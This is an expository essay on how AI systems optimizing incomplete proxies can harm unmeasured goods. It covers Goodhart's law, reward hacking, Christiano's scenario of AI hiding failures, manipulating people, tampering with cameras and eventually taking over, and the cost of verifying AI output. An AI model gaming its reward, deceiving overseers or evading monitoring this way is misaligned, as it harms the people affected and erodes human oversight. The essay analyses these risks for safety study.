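*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by *L* attributes that people value, where more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute has a minimum level, and every increase in an attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources. People give an AI system a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the system keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

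Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. Suppose that the world has settled and that one missing attribute, say quiet streets, is still above its floor. The system could then give up a little quiet and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the world could not have settled. The same argument applies to every missing attribute that is still above its floor. Giving quiet streets no weight is enough to cause this, without any hostility to them.

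Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal." People may not mind if the floors are comfortable. Theorem 1 shows that the missing attributes fall to their floors, but it doesn't establish whether people are worse off as a result.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which they are. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, for any given level of value, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set.) When this holds, and the floor of some missing attribute is low enough, pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any chosen level. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, a system could pursue at least one incomplete proxy forever while overall value kept returning to an acceptable level.

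Diminishing returns are a typical reason the condition holds. The first hour of evening entertainment may be well worth losing an hour of sleep, but the sixth hour is worth less, and by then another hour of sleep is worth much more.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four. Their squares can total at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality.

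The starting values below, and a floor of zero for each attribute, are chosen for illustration.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Sum of squares | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 90 | 6 | 18 |
| Even balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Near the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

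At first, raising the proxy also raises true value. Between the start and the even balance, users lose a point each of diversity and well-being, but revenue and engagement quality rise by two points each. This brings true value to 20, the most these resources allow. After that, the loss for each small gain in revenue and engagement quality grows steadily, from an equal amount of diversity and well-being at the even balance to seven times as much near the end. The last 0.14 points on the proxy use up the two remaining points of diversity and well-being.

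True value doesn't fall below its starting level until the proxy passes about 13.4, nine-tenths of the way through its total rise. An honest evaluation at almost any earlier date would have found people better off than when the system arrived. Someone could therefore describe the system's record accurately and still be wrong about where it is heading. We would need evidence from real recommendation systems to know whether they have followed this path.

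The loss in the example stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. A different constraint, also invented for illustration, shows how the losses described by Theorem 2 can grow without limit. Let *x* be a measured good and *y* an unmeasured one, let overall value be *x* + *y*, and let resources allow any combination with 10ˣ + *y* ≤ 10. When *y* is 0, the system can raise *x* to 1. To raise *x* to 2 it has to push *y* down to −90, and to raise *x* to 3 it has to push *y* down to −990. Overall value falls from 1 to −88 to −987 as the indicator rises. Many real goods do have a natural floor, since nobody can have fewer than zero hours of free time, so the theorem is better read as a warning about goods that can get much worse than as a forecast of infinite harm.

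### How a measure comes apart from its goal

Goodhart's law overlaps with these models but is broader. Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The version people usually quote, about a measure that becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits its wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the collapse can happen.

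The mildest form, *regressional* Goodhart, comes from ordinary error. Anyone who picks the highest scorers on an imperfect test also picks people who were lucky on the day. If true ability and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, someone who scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points above average in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest players may disappoint, but height is still a better guide than nothing. The paper describes this variant as the easiest to deal with, because a careful selector can discount the scores.

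*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which they learned to trust it. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so it is least reliable in a hurricane. Similarly, the recommendation system's proxy and true value rise together until the even balance, then diverge.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure, or something connected with it, and this breaks the measure's link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with AI-written answers. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, may learn to favour length. Training to raise its scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

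*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

In all four variants the measure becomes a worse guide to the goal, but it can still be accurate about what it records. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's school example, the test can measure the tested skills perfectly while everything else declines. Checking only whether the scores are accurate would not reveal that decline.

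*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the gap between a measure and the true goal changes as selection becomes more extreme. The result depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. If enormous errors are much rarer than enormous successes, most of the highest scores are real successes, and stronger optimization remains useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the benign case. If enormous errors are common, they fill the top of the ranking, and further optimization becomes useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. For example, a person who searches a billion stock-trading rules for the one with the best past record will probably find a lucky rule rather than a good one.

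### When pursuing a proxy does no harm

Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, accepts that proxies do not always become harmful and that stronger optimization does not always hurt. The models suggest that people can pursue an incomplete measure safely, or at least with limited damage, under several conditions.

Pursuing a measured target can also improve things the measure leaves out. Learning to read, for example, raises a child's test scores and also lets her enjoy novels that aren't on the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the case for a bonus is stronger when tasks make each other easier. If the interaction term in the teacher's cost changes from +½*tu* to −½*tu*, each extra unit of bonus raises her effort on untested skills by two-thirds of a unit instead of lowering it by the same amount. Wang and Huang accept that effort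 on scored qualities can benefit unscored ones, but they argue that some shortfall remains as long as the overlap is imperfect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out such benefits by assumption, because every attribute in it competes for the same resources. It therefore fits best where people have already made the easy improvements.

Limited optimization can also help. In the recommendation example, a system that stopped at a proxy value of 10 would have produced the best possible result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general version, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, pursuing even a very crude proxy can improve on the starting point if the system is suitably restrained. The paper also argues that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe, though it notes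 that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flawed goals have been benign. Developers already restrain AI systems by keeping them close to their earlier behaviour during training, or by stopping training early. Goldilocks' Law proves that a right amount of restraint exists but gives no way to find it, and the proxy value alone doesn't show where to stop.

A floor limits how much anyone can take from the goods that the proxy leaves out. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4 in the recommendation example, the system would finish with a true value of 19.7, well above the starting 18. A floor of about 2.3 would be enough to prevent a net loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule, that the system may not change the omitted attributes. With diversity and well-being held at 6, the system can still use the spare resources to raise the other two attributes, and true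 value reaches 19.5 out of a possible 20.

Enforcement is difficult because nobody has written down the long list of things that must not change. But a floor does not always require measurement. A properly enforced legal right to graze animals in the German forests would have protected some of the villagers' fodder without anyone weighing it.

Probably the most important objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that it holds total resources fixed, which leaves out growth. Suppose that better technology raises the limit on the sum of squares from 100 to 162. The system then ends with revenue and engagement quality at 9 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a true value of 18, the same as at the start. With any further growth, people come out ahead. But this conclusion depends on adding the four attributes together, which assumes that enough advertising revenue can fully make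 up for a miserable community. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's building example, a job done with no care is worth nothing, however quickly the contractor finishes. People who disagree about whether growth makes up for hidden losses may really disagree about which goods can replace each other.

People can revise the proxy as they go. At each moment, it should include the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. In their example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose the first two as the proxy. But optimizing that proxy eventually pushes revenue and engagement quality above diversity and well-being, at which point the order of sensitivities reverses and the proxy is no longer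 the right one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the proxy can make every step an improvement, if the system changes the world slowly and gives up an attribute missing from the proxy only to gain something the proxy includes. Without that second condition, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the system off immediately. If the system also leaves everything outside the current proxy unchanged, repeated revision leads to the best possible state.

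This is encouraging, but it assumes that people can see the level of every attribute each time they revise, including those the proxy leaves out. They also have to notice a problem before it has gone too far. Prussian foresters could have revised their tables every year and still learned about the exhausted soil only when the second crop of spruce grew badly.

### Rewarding means as if they were ends

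The proxies discussed so far count some of the things people want and leave out others. Most indicators in public life measure what people want less directly, because they track means. Governments count school attendance because they hope children will learn, and police forces count arrests because they hope streets will become safer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewarding a means even slightly for its own sake can produce the worst possible result.

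Their example has three stages. An agent usually has to wait a long time for an opportunity. When one comes, the agent enters an intermediate stage, which is unpleasant and has a true value of −1. It can stay there or move on to success, which is worth a large amount and after which it returns to waiting. If, for illustration, success is worth 20 and an opportunity comes in one period out of a hundred, an agent that always moves on takes about 102 periods to complete a cycle and gains 19, or roughly 0.19 per period.

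Now suppose that the designers, who know that the intermediate stage leads to success, give it a reward of 1. A complete cycle earns the agent 21 points in 102 periods, about 0.21 per period, but staying in the intermediate stage earns 1 point every period, so the agent stays there forever. Its score is high, but the true result is −1 in every period, the worst possible outcome. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate stage causes this, even though success is worth a hundred times as much.

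Developers can make this mistake without intending to reward means. Many AI systems learn what people want from the choices people make, and people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy. A system that infers from this choice that the person likes vegetables will serve more of them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a standard method of learning from choices completely confuses means with ends. They also cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a ladder to get a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward gave it points for being close to success.

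The paper proves its result only for the three-stage example and leaves a general theorem for later work. It predicts trouble where success is valuable but hard to repeat and the agent can stay at an intermediate step without limit. Its hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with short periods of resisting a compulsion and builds up to longer ones. A system rewarded for each short success might repeat the easy exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end.

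Designers can sometimes reward progress without rewarding repetition. A method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 gives points for moving towards a goal and takes them away for moving back, so going round in circles earns nothing. Some public indicators have a similar protection. A clinic that counts children who have completed a course of vaccination can't count the same child twice. But a job centre that counts appointments can count the same unemployed person every week for years, and it loses those appointments if the person finds work.

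## How could AI-run systems improve every measured result while life gets worse?

A job centre can arrange many pointless appointments even without AI, but its manager can phone a few jobseekers and ask whether they have found work. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes a future in which checks like this stop working.

Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wanted to replace the popular image of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious machine takes its makers by surprise. Part I of his essay describes a slower failure. AI systems become extremely good at improving whatever people can measure, institutions come to depend on them, and people gradually lose the ability to steer. (Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.)

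### Getting what you can measure

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try different messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of how Bob reacts and search for whatever is most likely to win him over. Both methods depend on quick, countable results.

Now suppose that a friend wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. The friend can't measure the next morning whether the advice was good. Trial and error alone isn't enough, because the friend has to understand why the advice should lead to a good outcome. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way.

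| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported satisfaction with life | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

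Institutions already find the goals on the left easier to pursue than those on the right. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because a computer can try far more strategies than any campaign manager or police chief.

At first, measured results and actual conditions mostly improve together. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer will probably start by making the streets safer. Later, Christiano expects, the remaining gains will come from hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating or coercing citizens. He also expects companies that maximise profit to increasingly manipulate their customers and capture their regulators. Investors will own shares in ever more profitable firms, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers will convince them that they have succeeded when they haven't.

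The same thing happened with the recommendation system in the earlier worked example. Christiano adds that the gap between measure and goal also affects the evidence people would use to notice it. Once a police force has learned to suppress complaints, anyone who knows this will no longer be reassured by a low number of complaints, but most people won't know.

### Why people might fail to correct it

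Christiano expects people to cope for a while by recognising bad proxies, improving them and banning the worst abuses. But as the economy grows more complicated, people can no longer work out the right repairs unaided. They then hand that job to AI systems too, and those systems also need a measurable objective. For example, a reformer who asks an AI to fix misleading crime figures has to define what would count as fixing them.

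There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense it, but their reform movements would be poorly aimed. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, with some justification, since people really would be getting richer for a time.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on the risks of AI, Christiano explained why a long record of successful repairs might not help. Suppose an employee cares only about his weekly performance reviews, so he fakes one week's numbers. His manager finds out the week after, and she then also judges each week's work by how it looks a month later. He knows she would catch him, so he stops cheating and does useful work.

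The manager can deal with every fraud she has discovered by lengthening the review period. But this doesn't help with a fraud she never discovers, or discovers only after losing control of the reviews. Christiano said it was unclear whether AI systems could ever succeed at such a fraud, and he thought the uncertainty would make it hard for people to act. They would have a general worry, no specific remedy, and AI workers that had been very useful so far.

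He compared the likely result to the life of a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything. This person can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

### How bad, how likely and how long?

In the comments under his essay, Christiano said he thought people could probably build AI systems that avoid killing anyone, for example by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. Those videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because to see the problem, a viewer would need to understand facts too complicated for humans.

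Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected that Christiano had warned elsewhere that an AI system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that most plausible ways of tampering would leave early hints that a weaker AI could detect and penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

He also thought it more likely than not that people would align AI with their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. Speaking to Filan two years later, he guessed that the risk of failing to do so made the future 10 or 20 percent worse on average, counting the cases where all goes well.

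Christiano told Shulman that Part I was misleading about how slow the decline would be, because an open takeover by machines might follow about a year after things first went wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time people could still have changed the outcome. He later clarified that AI systems seeking power were the main way the problem would become permanent. Bad measures are therefore only part of the catastrophe he describes, much as surveys were only one of Scott's four conditions.

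Some readers of Christiano's essay imagine people leading excellent lives, with love and justice intact, but with almost no say over the long-term future. Others imagine daily life getting worse. The essay partly supports both readings, since it predicts rising wealth as well as coercive policing. Losing influence over the future is a serious loss even for people who live comfortably, but it does not mean that their daily lives get worse. Christiano describes how daily life could get worse but does not show that it would.

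### Machine classification and its hidden feedback

Christiano's scenario requires people to mistake a managed result for a real one. Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade think ordinary online services already encourage a similar mistake. In their 2023 paper *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, they use "high-tech modernism" to mean organising social, economic and political life with machine learning. These machine-learning systems sort people into categories, as a bureaucracy does, and continuously adjust to what people do, as a market does.

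A traditional clerk sorts people into a few fixed and familiar categories, such as married or Irish. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and each choice of film can move a viewer from one to another or, in principle, create a new one. Farrell and Fourcade accept that machine learning loses much less information than paper records did. It can also pick up some tacit knowledge, such as a particular musician's style. This partly answers Scott's complaint that official categories are too crude.

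However, the new categories are harder to argue with. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people change their behaviour in response to how institutions classify them. They may grow into a label or fight it, and officials may then revise the label. But people can only do this knowingly if they know the label exists. Farrell and Fourcade argue that the worst high-modernist governments ignored complaints, whereas a machine-learning system can reclassify people continually without their learning that there is something to complain about.

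Their main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by characteristics such as sex and race, or by where they lived. Redlining, the refusal of loans to poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods, was visible on a map, and the residents of a redlined district shared a grievance. After the law banned such open discrimination, lenders increasingly turned to individual risk scores. Machine learning lets them use much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial gaps can persist under these scores, but an applicant who is refused a loan partly because of her phone's battery level will probably never know, and she has no neighbours who share her grievance to organise with.

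Farrell and Fourcade also explain how the results can look like people's own wishes. A video site shows a user what has kept similar people watching, the user clicks on some of it, and the site treats the clicks as evidence of what she wants. Her choices are real, but the company decided what to show her and which goal its software should maximise. Asking whether people freely choose a measured result, one of the easiest ways to check it, therefore becomes less reliable.

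The essay illustrates its interpretation with examples but does not measure how often people are misled. In *High-Tech Modernism* (2023), a friendly response, the investor and economist William Janeway suggests several limits to the idea. It seems to fit the capitalist West, but China and Russia would need a different analysis. He also suggests that machine learning is weaker than its reputation. As data sets grow, false correlations multiply and real causes become harder to find, and the meaning of any pattern depends on the circumstances in which people produced the data.

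Janeway wanted more attention paid to work, where software now directs drivers and staff in call centres and warehouses. He also saw signs that society was pushing back: critics had challenged the use of algorithms in sentencing and parole, Uber and Airbnb had found that they could not ignore old regulations, and American officials had taken a renewed interest in antitrust law. He wondered whether this might begin a broader countermovement, though he sounded more hopeful than sure. If he is right, hidden classification is easier to resist than Farrell and Fourcade fear, because journalists, courts and unions can expose a system that individual users can't see.

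### A social goal written as a formula

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI planner that sets taxes to pursue a goal for a whole simulated society. Four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some earn much more than others because they differ in building skill. At the start of each simulated year, the planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the agents share the revenue equally. Both the agents and the planner learn by trial and error.

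In one version the planner's score is

equality × productivity

On an equality scale from 0 to 1, a hypothetical economy with an equality of 0.5 and an output of 1,000 coins scores 500, the product of the two. A tax that raises equality to 0.6 and lowers output to 900 would score 540, so the planner would choose it. This score leaves out how hard the agents work. They have some protection, because each agent weighs effort against income when it decides what to do. In the other version, the planner's score includes the burden of work, and with ten agents the two scores led to different tax schedules.

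The planner did well by its own standard, equality times productivity. In the main four-agent economy, it scored over 12 percent higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates from the distribution of incomes and how people respond to taxes. With ten agents, it scored 8.6 percent higher. It outperformed the formula even though high earners learned to shift income between years to use low-rate brackets.

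But the AI's tax schedule looked strange. On average, it set the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues write that the complexity of these economies makes an intuitive explanation impossible, and they regard the differences between schedules as a sign that the method adapts well. A minister who received such a schedule could check the score but not the reasoning, so anything missing from the score would be easy to overlook. Zheng and colleagues say that the results are not ready for real policy, and they warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI's recommendation.

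Later projects use language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner also beat Saez's approach in simulation, by increasing equality without losing much productivity. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, tried to include more of what people care about. They simulated up to a hundred workers with written biographies and incomes based on United States census data. The planner tries to maximise

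Σ *uᵢ* / *zᵢ*

where *uᵢ* is a worker's well-being and *zᵢ* is the worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives poorer people more weight, so a gain in well-being for someone who earns $20,000 counts five times as much as the same gain for someone who earns $100,000. In the fuller version, well-being is

*u* = (*ẑ*^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *ψl*^*δ* − (1 − *s*)*φ*

The first term is the benefit of income after tax (*ẑ*), and *η* controls how quickly extra money loses its value. The second is the burden of working *l* hours. For the third, a language model judges whether the worker is satisfied with the tax policy and sets *s* to 1 for yes or 0 for no. A dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount *φ*.

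One simulated entrepreneur, earning about $180,000, shows what this last term leaves out. The model's reasoning is that he keeps enough of each extra dollar and that his overall tax rate is acceptable, but that government spending still feels inefficient. The model then marks him as satisfied, so his complaint about spending has no effect on the planner's score. Karten and colleagues also let the workers object by voting each year on whether to replace the planner, but these voters are simulated too.

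Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a country that agrees it wants less economic inequality and lets an AI system experiment with taxes on its actual population, adjusting them continuously as people respond. Policymakers would have to choose the goal, the taxes and exemptions the system may change, and the data it may use. They would need some rule against levelling down, since a formula that rewarded only equality could be maximized by making everyone equally poor. The available data would also influence the goal, because a state can record how much money people have more easily than what they can do with it.

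The thought experiment assumes that the system works as intended, and Mökander and Schroeder still find drawbacks. Citizens value freedom as well as equality, and many think of tax as something they owe one another. A system that maximises equality gives no weight to freedom or this sense of mutual obligation unless someone adds them. It might also learn to shape people's attitudes to taxation. The public would then choose the goal using preferences the system had helped to form, so public approval would be poor evidence that the goal was right.

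Mökander and Schroeder also see a real benefit, which is that a government has to state what it is trying to achieve in order to write a formula. Most citizens can't follow the details of tax policy, but they can argue about whether a poor person's gain should count five times as much as a rich person's. In existing tax systems, that weighting may be hidden in hundreds of exemptions. The formula still leaves things out, but everyone can see what it omits.

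### Haven't people corrected bad measures before?

Critics of Christiano's scenario point to earlier tools, such as the simplex method, an efficient way of finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. The mathematician George Dantzig invented it in the late 1940s and later used it on an early IBM computer to plan his own diet. He told his wife to serve whatever menu it produced. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up.

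On this view, people apply a new method too widely, notice where it fails, and stop using it there. For example, someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make us forget about love and justice because no program could calculate them, but this does not seem to have happened.

Dantzig could check his computed diet before eating it, and the huge quantity of vinegar was an obvious mistake. People would have less warning with an AI system already in operation, and its mistakes might be harder to spot. Defenders of Christiano's scenario also say that it applies only when AI does most of the work in the economy, perhaps over 90 percent, which has no precedent. This is a fair reply, but it also means that there is little direct historical evidence for the scenario.

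Donald Hobson, another commenter on Christiano's essay, considered systems closer to present ones. An AI that has to minimise jams by controlling a city's traffic lights might send drivers round in circles, because moving cars don't count as a jam. One that has to reduce crime might make the crime-reporting form longer. People would soon notice and block both tricks. Hobson expected repeated scandals to slow the adoption of AI and keep the remaining damage small, no worse than that of modern capitalism.

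Hobson's examples also suggest how this process could go wrong. He accepts that a crime-reduction system might, after many such corrections, find a method that nobody notices. Each correction removes only a trick that people have detected. The danger depends on how many harmful tricks people would never detect, and Hobson thinks there are few.

Around 2019 critics also objected that AI was already in wide use and the predicted decline had not appeared. Defenders answered that AI still played a very small part in the economy, a defence that becomes weaker as AI's role grows. Some added that biased classifiers and social-media feeds were early cases, but that claim needs evidence from those particular systems. Unlike the critics, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the decline had begun before machine learning, and that institutions could already barely pursue anything without a quick measure of success.

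If Mowshowitz is right, AI may not be the main cause. Tobias Baumann asked Christiano why powerful AI should worsen an old human failing when it might equally reduce it. Christiano replied that machine learning at the time mostly meant trying many things and repeating what worked. He agreed that advanced AI did not have to work this way.

Another objection is that measurability is only one of many limits on AI. Machine learning has also struggled with cause and effect and with subjects that have little data, such as whole economies, where a country may have only a few hundred figures for national output. A pessimist could build a story of disaster on any of these weaknesses. Defenders of the argument expect the other weaknesses to fade as AI improves and think the dependence on measurement is more likely to remain. That seems right for systems trained entirely on scores, since a more capable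 learner will just get better scores, but it is less clear for systems that can work out what people mean.

### Could capable AI solve the problem it creates?

Several commenters on Christiano's essay expected AI to help. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that the problem in Part I might be solved by default, because people would naturally use powerful AI to improve their own reasoning. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might combine easily measured goals with a detailed understanding of the world, in which case good proxies could represent them. Another commenter proposed judging plans by a wide variety of measures, so that a trick that worked on one would fail on others.

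Shulman thought a long, gradual decline was unlikely. He argued that people whose AI systems were fairly well aligned would use them at once to build better ones and to undo harms such as social-media feeds that maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, he thought they would lose nearly everything.

A good AI adviser could help Bob decide how to vote by asking what he cares about, finding the relevant evidence and pointing out where his reasons conflict. That would serve a goal in the right-hand column of Christiano's table. But if the developers train the adviser on Bob's rating of the conversation, it will learn to make him feel confident and well informed, which belongs in the left-hand column, and he may not be able to tell the difference.

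A commenter called SoerenMind noted that AI can safely help with alignment if people can check its solutions, but that supervising AI would then have been fairly easy anyway. This is a little too pessimistic, because people can often check an answer they could never have found themselves. For example, an AI might suggest that a fall in reported burglaries does not reflect a real fall in burglary, and name a hundred households that stopped reporting. A researcher could visit those households and ask. The hope that AI can help is therefore well founded where someone can afford to test its advice against evidence from outside the reports. It is much weaker where people rely on a second AI system trained on the same ratings as the first.

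### What changes when software replaces the official

Scott's officials also pursued crude goals, and AI systems differ from them in speed, in scale and in the staff they replace.

A German forester who planted spruce might wait eighty years for the harvest, whereas training in Zheng and colleagues' simulations compares billions of economic designs. This speed helps when a mistake shows up quickly in the data, because the system can also correct it quickly. But soil exhaustion, or the effect on adults of a childhood spent with a new technology, appears no sooner when the system runs faster, so a faster optimiser can do more before the first evidence of these slow losses arrives.

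Scale matters because it can leave people with nothing to compare their results with. German foresters could still compare the new spruce with the old mixed woods that survived. Filan's interview with Christiano describes a world in which every human has ten AI workers, all with the same misplaced interest in good reviews. People unhappy with the results would have nobody comparably efficient to turn to. A single system can instead treat each person differently, which also makes comparison difficult, because two neighbours who are treated differently can't easily tell whether they have the same problem.

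The old bureaucracies also had clerks, inspectors and caseworkers, who used some judgement when they applied the rules. Mökander and Schroeder discuss the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue for automating this work. An official with discretion has power over the people he deals with, and may use it to favour friends or punish people he dislikes. Software that applies the same rule to everybody frees them from his whims, much as the rule of law does. Mökander and Schroeder agree, but add that inconsistent enforcement has also softened the effect of laws. If governments carried out every rule exactly as written, we might find that we were uncomfortable with the rules.

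That discovery could be useful. Suppose a benefits office rejects any form that arrives late, but a clerk quietly accepts late forms from people who were in hospital. Her kindness helps the applicants at her counter, but it keeps legislators from learning how harsh the deadline is. Software that rejected every late form might cause enough anger to get the deadline changed. Designers could also let an AI system read a letter from the hospital and make an exception, perhaps more fairly than a tired clerk would.

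They would then have to decide how to judge the system's exceptions. If they judged it by the number of appeals, it might learn to be lenient with applicants who were likely to appeal and strict with those too ill to do so. The clerk didn't need this measure because she could see that the man in front of her was still wearing his hospital wristband.

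## Does AI produce more than people can check?

The clerk's check cost nothing because the man was standing at her counter. When software decides ten thousand cases overnight, somebody has to pay to check the decisions. In the working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the economy around that expense. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of that work people can afford to check. People may then miss errors because checking is too expensive, rather than because they have lost the ability to see what is wrong, as in Christiano's scenario.

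### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is

*c*_A = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

where *H* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is the private data a firm holds. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify is

*c*_H = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's pay, *t* is the time before reality shows whether the work was good, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait ten years. The wait is costly even if the expert reads the proposal in an afternoon, because someone has to answer for the result until the truth comes out. Experience lowers the cost, since a seasoned expert can often foresee how things will turn out.

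Experienced people also charge more. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much, and by the formula each check costs twice as much. The people best able to check AI's work may be too expensive to check most of it.

### Four zones of work

A firm gains by automating a task when the cost of automating it, *c*_A, is below the human wage. It can afford to check the result when the cost of checking, *c*_H, is below its checking budget, *B*. These two tests sort all work into four zones.

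| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A junior analyst's market research |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Tutoring a child |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing which new companies to fund |

Catalini and colleagues discuss the analyst, the investor and an AI tutor that keeps pupils happy by giving them answers, so satisfaction scores rise while the pupils learn less. The plumber is an added example of work that any customer can check, by seeing whether the pipe still leaks.

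Tasks can move between zones. The paper warns that work like the investor's is "dangerously easy to fake", because an agent can produce convincing quarterly results years before anyone knows whether the investments were good. A firm that accepts those results moves the job into the Runaway Risk Zone.

The **measurability gap** is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. The **verifiable share** is the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. Suppose that, of 100 equal tasks in an economy, 60 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to check, and 35 are both. The gap is only 10 points, but 25 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The gap is smaller than 25 because it also subtracts the 15 tasks that are affordable to check but not cheap to automate, even though being able to check those 15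 doesn't make the other 25 safer.

Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks, which they expect to multiply. If more computing power made all 100 tasks cheap to automate and checking stayed as it was, 50 tasks would go unchecked and the gap would also be 50 points.

### Why a firm would skip the check

Suppose a firm's AI agent writes software that has a 1 percent chance of causing \$100,000 of damage. The expected damage is \$1,000. A review costs \$300 and would catch the fault, so it is worth doing. But if the firm would have to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is \$100. It saves \$200 by skipping the review, and its customers and the public bear the other \$900 of expected damage. The firm would pay for the review only if it had to cover at least 30 percent of the damage.

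These figures are invented, but the model works the same way. Each firm weighs the cost of checking against the part of the damage it will have to pay for, so a firm that will pay for almost none of the damage spends almost nothing on checking. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray writes that AI systems now produce more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that often "the code ships anyway."

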